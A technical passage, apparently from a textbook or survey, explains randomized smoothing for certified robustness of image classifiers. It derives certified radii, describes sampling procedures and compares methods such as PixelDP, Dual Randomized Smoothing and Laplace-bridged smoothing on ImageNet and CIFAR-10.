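The first guarantee came from research on privacy. Differential privacy is a standard for answering questions about a database without revealing much about any one record in it. An algorithm that meets the standard adds enough random noise that changing one record barely changes the probability of any answer. For a randomized algorithm $M$, the requirement is that

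$$\Pr(M(x) \in S) \le e^{\beta}\,\Pr(M(x') \in S) + \gamma$$

for every set of outputs $S$ and every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ within the allowed distance of each other. Privacy researchers usually call the two numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but $\varepsilon$ already stands for the noise here. Small values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ mean strong privacy.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that this is also a statement about robustness. They treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If the noisy image satisfies the inequality, then so does anything a network of any size or design computes from it, because the network receives only the noisy image. They called the method PixelDP and published it at a security conference in 2019.

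PixelDP averages the network's scores, but the argument also covers votes, which are scores of 0 or 1. The first step is to move from probabilities to expected scores. Averaging the inequality over all thresholds, as in the proof of the total variation bound, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[s(T(x))] \le e^{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[s(T(x'))] + \gamma$$

for any score $s$ between 0 and 1. Applied to the winner, this means that its share at $x'$ is at least $e^{-\beta}(p_A - \gamma)$. With $x$ and $x'$ exchanged, it means that no rival's share at $x'$ is above $e^{\beta} p_B + \gamma$. The winner stays ahead if the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to the condition of Lecuyer and colleagues:

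$$p_A > e^{2\beta}\,p_B + (1 + e^{\beta})\,\gamma.$$

To turn this into a distance, they used a standard formula for the amount of Gaussian noise that differential privacy needs. If the attacker can move the image by an L2 distance of $d$, it is enough that

$$\sigma = \frac{d}{\beta}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\gamma}}, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

With $\sigma$ fixed, a larger $d$ requires a larger $\beta$ or $\gamma$, which makes the condition harder to meet. The certified radius is the largest $d$ for which some $\beta$ and $\gamma$ satisfy both formulas.

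In the one-dimensional example, the best choice of $\beta$ is about 0.72. At $d = 0.14$, the noise formula gives $\gamma \approx 0.046$, and the right-hand side of the condition is about 0.81, just below the winner's share of 0.84. At $d = 0.15$, no $\beta$ satisfies the condition, so the radius is about 0.14, a third of the radius from the total variation bound.

The loss comes from the noise formula, which overstates how much noise the privacy inequality needs and does not cover $\beta = 0$. The condition itself is at least as flexible as the total variation bound. With $\beta = 0$, the inequality limits the total variation distance to $\gamma$, and the condition becomes the familiar requirement that the lead exceed $2\gamma$. The noise formula also limits the radius PixelDP can certify to about $0.57\,\sigma$, even for a unanimous vote.

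The guarantee was still enough to certify networks that could not be certified before. On ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 60 percent at an L2 distance of 0.1, enough to change one pixel value by about 25 steps out of 255. Accuracy on clean images fell by 8.5 percentage points, from 77.5 percent. They avoided retraining the whole classifier, Inception-v3, by putting a small network in front of it that adds the noise and then reconstructs the image. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, PixelDP was 55 percent accurate under attack at an L2 distance of 0.5, compared with 17 percent for an earlier certified defense.

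### A larger radius from Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept the noise and the voting but measured the difference between the two noise distributions in another way. The Rényi divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\,\ln\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

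where the order $\alpha$ is a number above 1 that the user can choose. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. A higher order gives more weight to the places where $P$ is much larger than $Q$.

The proof compares two limits on this quantity. For Gaussian noise around two inputs at distance $d$, the divergence is exactly $\alpha d^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Running the base classifier on the noisy inputs cannot increase it, so the votes at $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most that much. Li and colleagues then worked out the smallest divergence that could put a different class in the lead. If $\alpha d^2/2\sigma^2$ is below that minimum, the winner must be the same at both inputs. Taking the best order gives the radius

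$$\sup_{\alpha>1}\sqrt{-\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha}\,\ln\!\left(1 - p_A - p_B + 2\left(\frac{p_A^{\,1-\alpha} + p_B^{\,1-\alpha}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right)}.$$

With two classes and $\alpha = 2$, the formula simplifies to $\sigma\sqrt{-\ln(4\,p_A\,p_B)}$. When the vote is evenly split, $4\,p_A\,p_B$ is 1 and the radius is zero. As the vote becomes unanimous, $p_B$ goes to zero and the radius grows without limit, whereas PixelDP's radius has a ceiling.

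In the one-dimensional example, the simple version gives a radius of 0.396, and using the best order, about 1.5, raises it only to 0.401. That is nearly three times PixelDP's radius but still below the 0.44 from the total variation bound.

### The tight radius

Cohen and colleagues then proved the largest radius that anyone can derive from the two vote shares:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

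The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, a share of 0.841 becomes 1 and a share of 0.159 becomes −1. In the example, the radius is therefore $0.25 \times (1 - (-1)) = 0.50$.

The original proof works with the worst possible base classifier. A shorter one came from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, who derived the same radius from a limit on how fast a Gaussian average can change. Let $s$ be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let $p(x)$ be its average over Gaussian noise around $x$. The lemma is that, for any two inputs at distance $d$,

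$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x)) - \Phi^{-1}(p(x'))\,\right| \le \frac{d}{\sigma}.$$

Moving the input by one noise level thus changes the converted share by at most 1. How much the share itself can change depends on its starting value. A share of 0.5 could fall to 0.16, but a share of 0.999 could fall only to about 0.98. The total variation bound would allow either share to fall by 0.38.

The radius follows from the lemma in a few lines. For hard smoothing, take $s$ to be 1 where $f$ votes for A and 0 elsewhere, so that $p(x)$ is A's share. The lemma limits how far this share can fall:

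$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A(x')) \ge \Phi^{-1}(p_A(x)) - \frac{d}{\sigma}.$$

Now do the same for any other class B. The lemma limits how far its share can rise:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_B(x')) \le \Phi^{-1}(p_B(x)) + \frac{d}{\sigma}.$$

Because $\Phi^{-1}$ always increases, the class with the larger share also has the larger converted share. A is therefore still ahead of B at $x'$ if

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A(x)) - \frac{d}{\sigma} > \Phi^{-1}(p_B(x)) + \frac{d}{\sigma}.$$

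Moving the terms in $d$ to one side and multiplying by $\sigma/2$ gives $d < R$. The runner-up has a larger share than any other rival, so a distance that is safe against it is safe against every rival.

If only the winner's share is known, the runner-up can have at most $1 - p_A$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(1 - p_A) = -\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, the radius becomes

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

which is positive whenever A has more than half of the votes. The proof also works if $p_A$ is a lower limit for the true share and $p_B$ an upper limit, which matters because users have to estimate both from samples.

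The table applies all four bounds to votes between two classes. The radii are in multiples of the noise level.

| Vote shares | PixelDP | Total variation | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 84.1% to 15.9% | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 99% to 1% | 0.55 | 1.32 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| Unanimous | 0.57 | 1.35 | unlimited | unlimited |

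When the vote is close, the simple overlap argument proves almost the same radius as the tight formula. The tight formula increases the radius most for inputs that the base classifier handles well under noise, which are the inputs with large radii.

### The worst possible base classifier

The proof of the lemma also shows why no larger radius is possible. Suppose A's share at $x$ is $p$. Among all base classifiers with that share at $x$, we look for the one that gives A the smallest share at $x'$.

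Consider a point $z$ where $f$ could vote for A. A vote there contributes to A's share at $x$ in proportion to the noise density around $x$, and to A's share at $x'$ in proportion to the density around $x'$. Let $u$ be the distance of $z$ from $x$, measured along the line towards $x'$. For two Gaussians with the same $\sigma$, the ratio of the second density to the first is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{u\,d - d^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

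The ratio depends only on $u$ and grows with it. The worst case for A at $x'$ is a base classifier that puts all of A's votes where the ratio is smallest, which means on every point with $u$ below some cutoff. Its boundary is a plane perpendicular to the perturbation, so the classifier is linear.

Any other arrangement with the same share at $x$ replaces some of A's votes at or below the cutoff ratio with votes at or above it. The removed and added votes make up equal shares at $x$, so A's share at $x'$ cannot fall. This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from.

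The share at $x$ is $p$ when the cutoff lies at $u = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. From $x'$ the same plane is closer by $d$, so A's share there is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

No base classifier can do worse, which proves one half of the lemma. Exchanging $x$ and $x'$ proves the other half. The argument also holds for scores between 0 and 1, which act as fractional votes at each point.

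Cohen and colleagues showed that the radius is tight by building a base classifier for which both limits in the proof are exact. It returns A on the near side of one plane and B on the far side of another, both perpendicular to the perturbation. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ add up to less than 1, other classes fill the strip between the planes. At $x$, the shares of A and B are exactly $p_A$ and $p_B$. Once the input moves further than $R$ towards B, B has a larger share than A, and $g$ no longer returns A.

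The planes can face in any direction, so for every perturbation longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ has a smoothed version that changes its prediction. Someone who knows only $p_A$ and $p_B$ can therefore prove robustness to perturbations inside a ball of radius $R$ and to no others. This is why Gaussian noise suits L2 distance.

Cohen and colleagues show that when the base classifier is linear and has two classes, smoothing leaves every prediction unchanged and $R$ equals the exact distance to the boundary. If that distance is $m$, the winner's share is $\Phi(m/\sigma)$ and the radius is $\sigma \times m/\sigma = m$. Doubling the noise doubles the first factor, $\sigma$, and halves the second, $m/\sigma$, so more noise does not by itself increase robustness.

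### A radius of 0.50 when the true one is unlimited

The base classifier in the one-dimensional example is far from the worst case. Its smoothed version predicts A at every input, so its true radius is unlimited, yet the tight formula certifies only 0.50.

The classifier with a single boundary at 1.5 has the same vote shares as $f$ at $x = 1$, so a proof of a larger radius would need some further fact about $f$ that rules out that classifier.

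The gap can be larger still. At a noise level of 0.15, the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 contains about 49.5 percent of the noise around $x = 1$. A still wins at every input, so the true radius is unlimited, but the certified radius at $x = 1$ is only about 0.002. Cohen and colleagues prove in the same way that the certified radius can be arbitrarily small even when the true radius is unlimited. "Tight" therefore means that the formula gives the largest radius that can be proven from its two numbers, and an attack just outside that radius may still fail.

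### ImageNet in 2019

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs. Their base classifier was ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on noisy photographs. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, and allowed at most a 0.1 percent chance that any given certificate was wrong. The table shows the certified accuracy they reported at four radii, using the noise level that worked best at each radius. Standard accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

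| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy | Change to each of 1,000 pixel values | Change to every pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 4 steps | 0.3 steps |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 8 steps | 0.7 steps |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 16 steps | 1.3 steps |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 24 steps | 2.0 steps |

The last two columns convert the radius into steps on the usual scale of 255, for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel. An attacker who concentrates the change on a few values can alter each of them much more. A radius of 0.5 allows a change of about 127 steps in a single value. A radius of 2.0 allows four values to go from black to white, and 3.0 allows nine.

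The standard accuracy of 57 percent listed at radius 2.0 in the original summary appears to be a mistake. It belongs to a noise level of 0.5, which certified nothing at radius 2.0 in the paper's detailed results. With 100,000 copies, even a unanimous vote at that noise level certifies a radius of only about $3.8\,\sigma$, or 1.9. The 19 percent came from a noise level of 1.0, for which the standard accuracy was 44 percent.

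These were strong results in 2019, when smoothing was the only certified defense shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. Guessing at random would be right 0.1 percent of the time. Researchers have since raised the figures with better base classifiers. But the certified results covered only small changes to the input. At radius 3.0, the smoothed classifier was certifiably right for about one photograph in eight, and even this radius does not cover a change of two steps in every pixel value.

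### Choosing the noise level

The radius $R$ grows in proportion to the noise level if the vote stays the same. But a noisier image is harder to classify, so the winning class's share of the vote usually falls, which reduces $R$. Which effect is stronger depends on the radius the user wants.

At radius 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of the ImageNet photographs with $\sigma = 0.25$, 46 percent with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 38 percent with $\sigma = 1$. At radius 1.0, they certified none with $\sigma = 0.25$, because the radius exceeded the limit of $3.8\sigma$, but 37 percent with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 33 percent with $\sigma = 1$. At radius 2.0, they certified photographs only with $\sigma = 1$. On CIFAR-10, $\sigma = 0.12$ gave a standard accuracy of 83 percent but no certificates at radius 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, they certified 14 percent of the images at radius 1.5, but standard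 accuracy was only 47 percent.

Larger images tolerate more noise. A photograph of a hummingbird is still recognizable at 224 by 224 pixels with noise that makes it hard to identify at 56 by 56. Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this mathematically with a base classifier that first averages every two-by-two block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves the standard deviation, so the classifier can take twice the noise at twice the resolution, and the certified radius doubles. The gain is smaller than the doubled radius suggests, because a change that looks the same at both resolutions affects four times as many pixels in the larger image, which also doubles its L2 size.

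The best noise level also varies widely from image to image. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) showed this in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by measuring the certified radius of individual CIFAR-10 images at many noise levels. Some images lose their certificate at a level where others reach their largest radius. Picking the best level for each image therefore looks like an easy improvement.

### Why the noise level cannot simply follow the input

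The proof compares the votes at $x$ with the votes at $x'$ and assumes that both come from noise with the same $\sigma$. If the attacker's change to the input also changes the noise level, the lemma does not cover the distribution of the votes at $x'$.

The one-dimensional example shows that the guarantee can then be false. Suppose a rule sets the noise level to 0.5 for inputs up to 1.02 and to 0.1 above that. At $x = 1$ the smoothed classifier returns A, and the formula gives a radius of 0.50. At $x' = 1.05$ the noise level is 0.1, and the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 now contains about 62 percent of the noisy inputs. The smoothed classifier therefore returns B, even though $x'$ is only 0.05 from $x$, a tenth of the radius.

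Sun and colleagues review earlier partial solutions. Wang and colleagues divided the input space into balls with a fixed noise level in each, and Alfarra and colleagues used a similar strategy. The program sets up the balls as test inputs arrive, so it has to store them, and the answer for one input can depend on earlier inputs. Súkeník and colleagues proved guarantees for a noise level that changes with the input, but only if it changes very little. Jeong and Shin's method, Multiscale, tries several fixed noise levels in turn and uses the largest one that yields a certificate, which is often not the level that gives the largest radius.

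### Dual Randomized Smoothing

The method of Sun and colleagues rests on the observation that the noise level does not have to be the same everywhere. It only has to be constant near the input in question. Suppose the rule picks the same noise level at every point within a distance $R_\sigma$ of $x$, and the usual formula at that noise level gives a radius $R_c$. Then the prediction is constant within the smaller of the two distances,

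$$R_{\text{final}} = \min(R_\sigma, R_c).$$

At any $x'$ closer to $x$ than both distances, the rule picks the same noise level as at $x$, so the usual proof applies. In the example, the rule picks 0.5 everywhere within 0.02 of $x = 1$. The correct guaranteed radius is therefore 0.02 instead of 0.50.

It remains to prove that the rule is constant near $x$. Sun and colleagues treat choosing the noise level as a classification problem, with one class for each allowed level, and solve it with a second smoothed classifier. A network called the variance estimator classifies noisy copies of the input, whose noise level is fixed at 1.0 in the main experiments. The most common prediction sets the noise level for the main classifier, and the usual certificate for the smoothed estimator gives $R_\sigma$.

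To train the estimator, they certified each training image at every allowed noise level with a small number of noisy copies and compared the resulting radii. Choosing a level that leaves an image with no certificate is worse than choosing one that slightly reduces its radius, so the training labels give partial credit to levels with nearly the best radius. They then briefly retrained the main classifier on the noise levels the estimator selects.

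Both certificates rely on sampling, so either one can fail, and the total chance of failure is at most the sum of their individual chances. Halving the allowed chance for each keeps the total within the original limit and barely reduces the radius. In one calculation, with a noise level of 1 and 100,000 copies, the main classifier's radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. All four classifiers first run the image through a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images. Sun and colleagues used the two fixed-level classifiers without further training, while Multiscale and Dual Randomized Smoothing both involved further training.

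| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise level 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed noise level 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize gains over Multiscale of 8.6, 17.1 and 9.1 percent at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, Multiscale is ahead by 8.2 points. The fixed noise level of 0.5 beats both methods from radius 0.5 to 1.5 but certifies nothing at 2.0.

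The results on CIFAR-10 are similar. At radius 0.5, Dual Randomized Smoothing certified 45.3 percent of the test images and Multiscale certified 39.2 percent, although Multiscale had higher standard accuracy (76.5 percent against 70.5 percent). A fixed noise level of 0.5 certified 49.5 percent at that radius but none at radius 1.75. At radius 1.75, Dual Randomized Smoothing certified 8.8 percent and a fixed noise level of 1.0 certified 7.3 percent.

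Dual Randomized Smoothing, which chooses a noise level for each image, can certify fewer images than a fixed level does. With a perfect estimator it would beat any fixed level, but the estimator sometimes picks a poor one, and sometimes the estimator's own radius is smaller than the classifier's and limits the certificate. The shortfall is clearest when the main classifier has had no extra training. At radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 on CIFAR-10, the best fixed level for each radius certified 57.0, 28.6 and 4.9 percent, while Dual Randomized Smoothing certified 41.3, 19.9 and 3.5 percent. A user who needs only one radius and knows it in advance is better off with a fixed level. The dual method is useful when a single classifier has to provide certificates over a wide range of radii.

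It also takes more computing, since each input goes through two rounds of noisy copies. With 10,000 copies per round on one graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing and 20.2 for Multiscale. An earlier step, finding the best noise level for every ImageNet training image, needed the most computing and took about 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

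## Running the smoothed classifier by sampling

Cohen and colleagues estimate $g$ with two sampling programs, PREDICT, which returns a class, and CERTIFY, which returns a class and a radius. Both can abstain, and both have a small probability $\alpha$ of giving a wrong answer, which the user sets in advance. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the order of a Rényi divergence.)

### PREDICT

PREDICT takes an input $x$ and a number of copies $n$, and works in four steps.

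1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to $x$ to make $n$ noisy copies, run $f$ on each, and count the votes for each class.
2. Find the two classes with the most votes. Call their counts $n_A$ and $n_B$.
3. Work out how often $n_A + n_B$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as $n_A$ to $n_B$.
4. If that probability is at most $\alpha$, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

The coin toss represents the case where the two classes are equally likely and the leader is ahead only by chance. With this test, PREDICT returns a class other than $g(x)$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Abstentions do not count as failures.

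If all the votes go to two classes and $\alpha = 0.001$, the leader needs 67 votes out of 100 for PREDICT to return it. It needs about 55 percent of the votes with 1,000 copies and about 52 percent with 10,000, so more copies let PREDICT return a class when the vote is closer. The table shows the results on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$.

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
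| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Nearly all the wrong answers were mistakes of $g$ itself, not sampling errors. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, but 7 of those points became wrong answers. Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 therefore lowers accuracy by only 4 points and cuts the time per prediction from 15 seconds to 0.15.

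### CERTIFY

A certificate requires both the winning class and a lower bound on that class's vote share. CERTIFY uses a separate sample for each.

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common class as a guess at the winner.
2. Classify a much larger number $n$ of new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes $k$ for the guessed class.
3. Compute a lower limit $\underline{p_A}$ for the true share of that class, which holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.
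4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses new copies to avoid a bias. Suppose two classes each have almost exactly half of the votes. If CERTIFY picked the leader and computed its limit from the same copies, an unusually high count for either class could produce a false certificate, and the chance of failure could be nearly twice $\alpha$. With separate samples, CERTIFY picks the class before counting the votes used for the limit. If it picks the wrong class in step 1, it usually abstains, because that class rarely gets more than half of the second sample.

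The limit in step 3 is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. It is the share $\underline{p_A}$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n, \underline{p_A}) \ge k\big) = \alpha.$$

If the true share were below the bound, a count of $k$ or more would have a probability below $\alpha$. The bound is valid for every $n$ and does not rely on a normal approximation to the binomial distribution. It applies to votes, so averaged probabilities need a different bound.

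CERTIFY does not estimate the runner-up's share of the votes separately, but assumes the runner-up could have all the remaining votes. Cohen and colleagues found that this usually reduces the certified radius only slightly, because most of the votes that don't go to the winner go to a single rival.

### The ceiling on the radius

Sampling also limits the radius that CERTIFY can return. The best possible result is that all $n$ copies get the same class. A class with a true share of $p$ wins every vote with probability $p^n$, so the lower limit is the solution of $p^n = \alpha$:

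$$\underline{p_A} = \alpha^{1/n}, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

With 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the lower limit is about 0.99993 and the radius is about $3.8\,\sigma$. Even a base classifier that labels every input "cat" gets no larger radius than this, although its true radius is unlimited.

The table shows how the ceiling rises with the number of copies. The last column gives CERTIFY's result for the one-dimensional example at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, if the sampled share matches the true share of about 84 percent. The exact shares give a radius of 0.50 for this example.

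| Noisy copies | Ceiling on the radius | Radius in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\,\sigma$ | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | $2.46\,\sigma$ | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | $3.20\,\sigma$ | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | $3.81\,\sigma$ | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 | $4.35\,\sigma$ | 0.50 |

For ordinary majorities, 10,000 copies give most of the available radius. Using more copies helps much only when the vote is nearly unanimous, and even then the radius grows slowly. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of $4\,\sigma$ takes roughly 100,000 copies, but their formula gives about 218,000.

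On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, certifying an image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph and 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. At the same speed, a million copies of the photograph would take about 18 minutes and raise the ceiling by only $0.54\,\sigma$. With 100,000 copies, reducing the failure probability $\alpha$ from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling only from $3.81\,\sigma$ to $3.64\,\sigma$.

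### One certificate and many

The 0.1 percent failure probability applies to one run of CERTIFY on one input. It holds for every input because only the noise is random. The noise has to be fresh, because the 0.1 percent no longer applies if an attacker knows the noise in advance and picks an input to suit it. Nor does it apply if a user runs CERTIFY many times on the same input and keeps the largest radius.

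Over many inputs the failures add up. If a user certifies the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.001$, up to ten of the certificates may be false on average, and nobody can tell which ones. The certified accuracies that researchers publish usually count every certificate as true. Cohen and colleagues call such figures approximate and derive a correction. Let $m$ be the number of test images, $\hat{a}$ the approximate certified accuracy and $\rho$ the allowed chance that the correction fails. Then the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

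$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\hat{a} - \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}} - \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right).$$

The 49 percent certified at radius 0.5 on 500 ImageNet photographs has a guaranteed minimum of about 48 percent when $\rho = 0.001$. This correction is too small to change any of the comparisons so far.

### Forcing an abstention

PREDICT may abstain even inside the certified radius, where $g$'s prediction does not change. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can look for a perturbation that leaves the correct class with barely more than half of the votes. In that case $g$ is still right, but the lead is too small for PREDICT to confirm.

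For the worst-case linear classifier, the winner's share at a distance $d$ from $x$ is $\Phi\big((R-d)/\sigma\big)$. With 100 copies, PREDICT abstains about half the time once the share falls to about 67 percent, which happens $0.43\,\sigma$ inside the certified radius. With 10,000 copies, it doesn't abstain that often until about $0.04\,\sigma$ inside the radius.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius in which the winner keeps a margin. The Gaussian lemma gives it directly. The winner's share stays at or above a chosen value $q$ within a distance of

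$$\sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

Requiring a minimum share of 75 percent shrinks the radius by $0.67\,\sigma$. With two classes and 100 copies, PREDICT then abstains at most about 3 percent of the time at any point inside the smaller ball.

### Rounding errors

The proofs assume that the program adds real numbers drawn from an exact Gaussian distribution. But computers store numbers to a limited number of digits and round after every addition. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that this rounding can make a certificate false.

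The problem is easiest to see in decimal arithmetic with three significant digits. Adding noise to 0 can give 0.0123, but adding noise to 1 cannot, because the noise would have to be −0.9877, which has four digits. The nearest three-digit values, −0.988 and −0.987, give 0.012 and 0.013. So although the two noise distributions overlap in theory, some of the numbers the computer can produce from one input cannot come from the other, and the last digits of a noisy copy can reveal which input it came from.

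Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that exploits this. It subtracts 210/255 from the noisy input, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the noisy input. With $\sigma = 0.5$, essentially every noisy copy of 210/255 passes this test, but only 46 percent of noisy copies of 0 do. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 at 210/255 and class 0 at 0, which is about 0.82 away. Yet the Clopper-Pearson bound certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, and even a looser bound certifies 1.26.

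The effect is stronger for images, because a base classifier can run the test on every pixel value. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that certifies a radius of 3.81 around any chosen CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 1$. Adding 1/255 to each of 512 randomly chosen pixel values, an L2 change of less than 0.09, reduces the expected score from nearly 1 to 0.2 or less. They also built a classifier with 100 percent certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

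They found no sign that ordinary training produces such classifiers. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the certified accuracies from a corrected procedure and the standard one differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at every noise level and radius. Fraud is the more realistic danger. A company that knew a regulator's test images could hide such a classifier inside a normal network and obtain large certificates for those images.

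The repair rounds the noisy image to whole pixel steps before the base classifier receives it. The usual proof still holds because it covers any base classifier, including one that rounds its input first. There are only finitely many rounded values, so the program can compute their probabilities to any precision and use random 64-bit integers to draw the rounded noisy image directly, without adding noise in floating-point arithmetic. The certificate therefore no longer depends on how well the software approximates a bell curve. For the first example, the repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6. The method suits images because their values are already whole steps. Inputs with arbitrary real values need a more complicated version.

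Drawing this noise separately for each image is slow. Certifying an ImageNet photograph with 10,000 copies takes 129 seconds instead of 8.65. Reusing one draw for all images cuts this to 8.67 seconds. Each certificate still fails with probability at most 0.1 percent, but one bad draw can now make many fail together. The correction for a whole test set requires independent failures, so it does not apply to reused noise.

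### Tampered random numbers

Even the corrected procedure needs a source of fair random bits. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) considered an attacker who controls that source, for example through the compiler or the cloud provider, but does not modify the classifier.

Such an attack can double the certified radius of a linear classifier. Suppose the boundary is at a distance $m$ and the compromised generator produces noise with half the stated standard deviation $\sigma$. The winner's share is then $\Phi(2m/\sigma)$ instead of $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, so the formula returns a radius of $2m$, although the true distance is $m$.

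Dahiya and colleagues first replaced the Gaussian noise with noise of another shape, such as Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. This distorted the certificates but was fairly easy to detect. Their second attack changed one bit in every 64 inside PCG64, the default random number generator of the widely used NumPy library. NumPy turns each 64-bit number into a Gaussian value. Some bits pick a slice of the bell curve, one sets the sign, and the rest set the position in the slice, so changing individual bits can change the shape of the noise. The attacks made the certificates overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81.

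The altered generator still passed the randomness tests from NIST, the American standards institute, at their default settings. Dahiya and colleagues want NIST to update its guidelines for machine learning. Until then, a user who relies on certificates should test the Gaussian noise as well as the random bits used to generate it.

### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Sampling requires thousands of runs of the network, so researchers have made many attempts to avoid it. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues replace those runs with one run and a calculation. They also aim to certify networks that were not trained on noisy images.

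The method approximates the network, up to its last layer, as linear near the input. Gaussian noise on the image then becomes approximately Gaussian noise on the raw class scores, and the program can compute its mean and spread from the network's derivatives. The method also treats the last layer's weights as slightly uncertain. A known approximation, the Laplace bridge, converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The program draws 100,000 such lists, which takes little compute, and counts how often the winning class has the highest number. It then applies a binomial bound and the Gaussian radius formula, as CERTIFY does.

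The time per image fell from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 on ImageNet and from 9.8 seconds to 0.7 on CIFAR-10. For one network on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, it fell from 690.9 seconds to 1.4, a factor of 494.

Lin and colleagues describe the guarantee as formal, but the binomial bound covers only the sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. They prove that the Laplace bridge becomes accurate as the spread of the scores shrinks, but the proof contains an unknown constant. The radius accounts for neither the error from the bridge nor the error from treating the network as linear. The linear approximation needs small noise, but noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical L2 norm of about 28. The Gaussian radius formula also requires a single fixed base classifier, whereas this method builds a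 new linear approximation at every input.

Their own results suggest that the error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the method reports a certified accuracy of 75.2 percent at radius 1.0 with $\sigma = 0.5$. That radius requires the correct class to win at least 97.7 percent of the votes on noisy copies. Ordinary sampling of networks trained without noise certified only 0.8 percent of images at radius 0.5, which requires only about 84 percent of the votes. If the two tests used comparable networks, as the description of the training indicates, most of the reported radii are wrong for the smoothed classifier. The radii are not certificates, though they may be useful as fast estimates.

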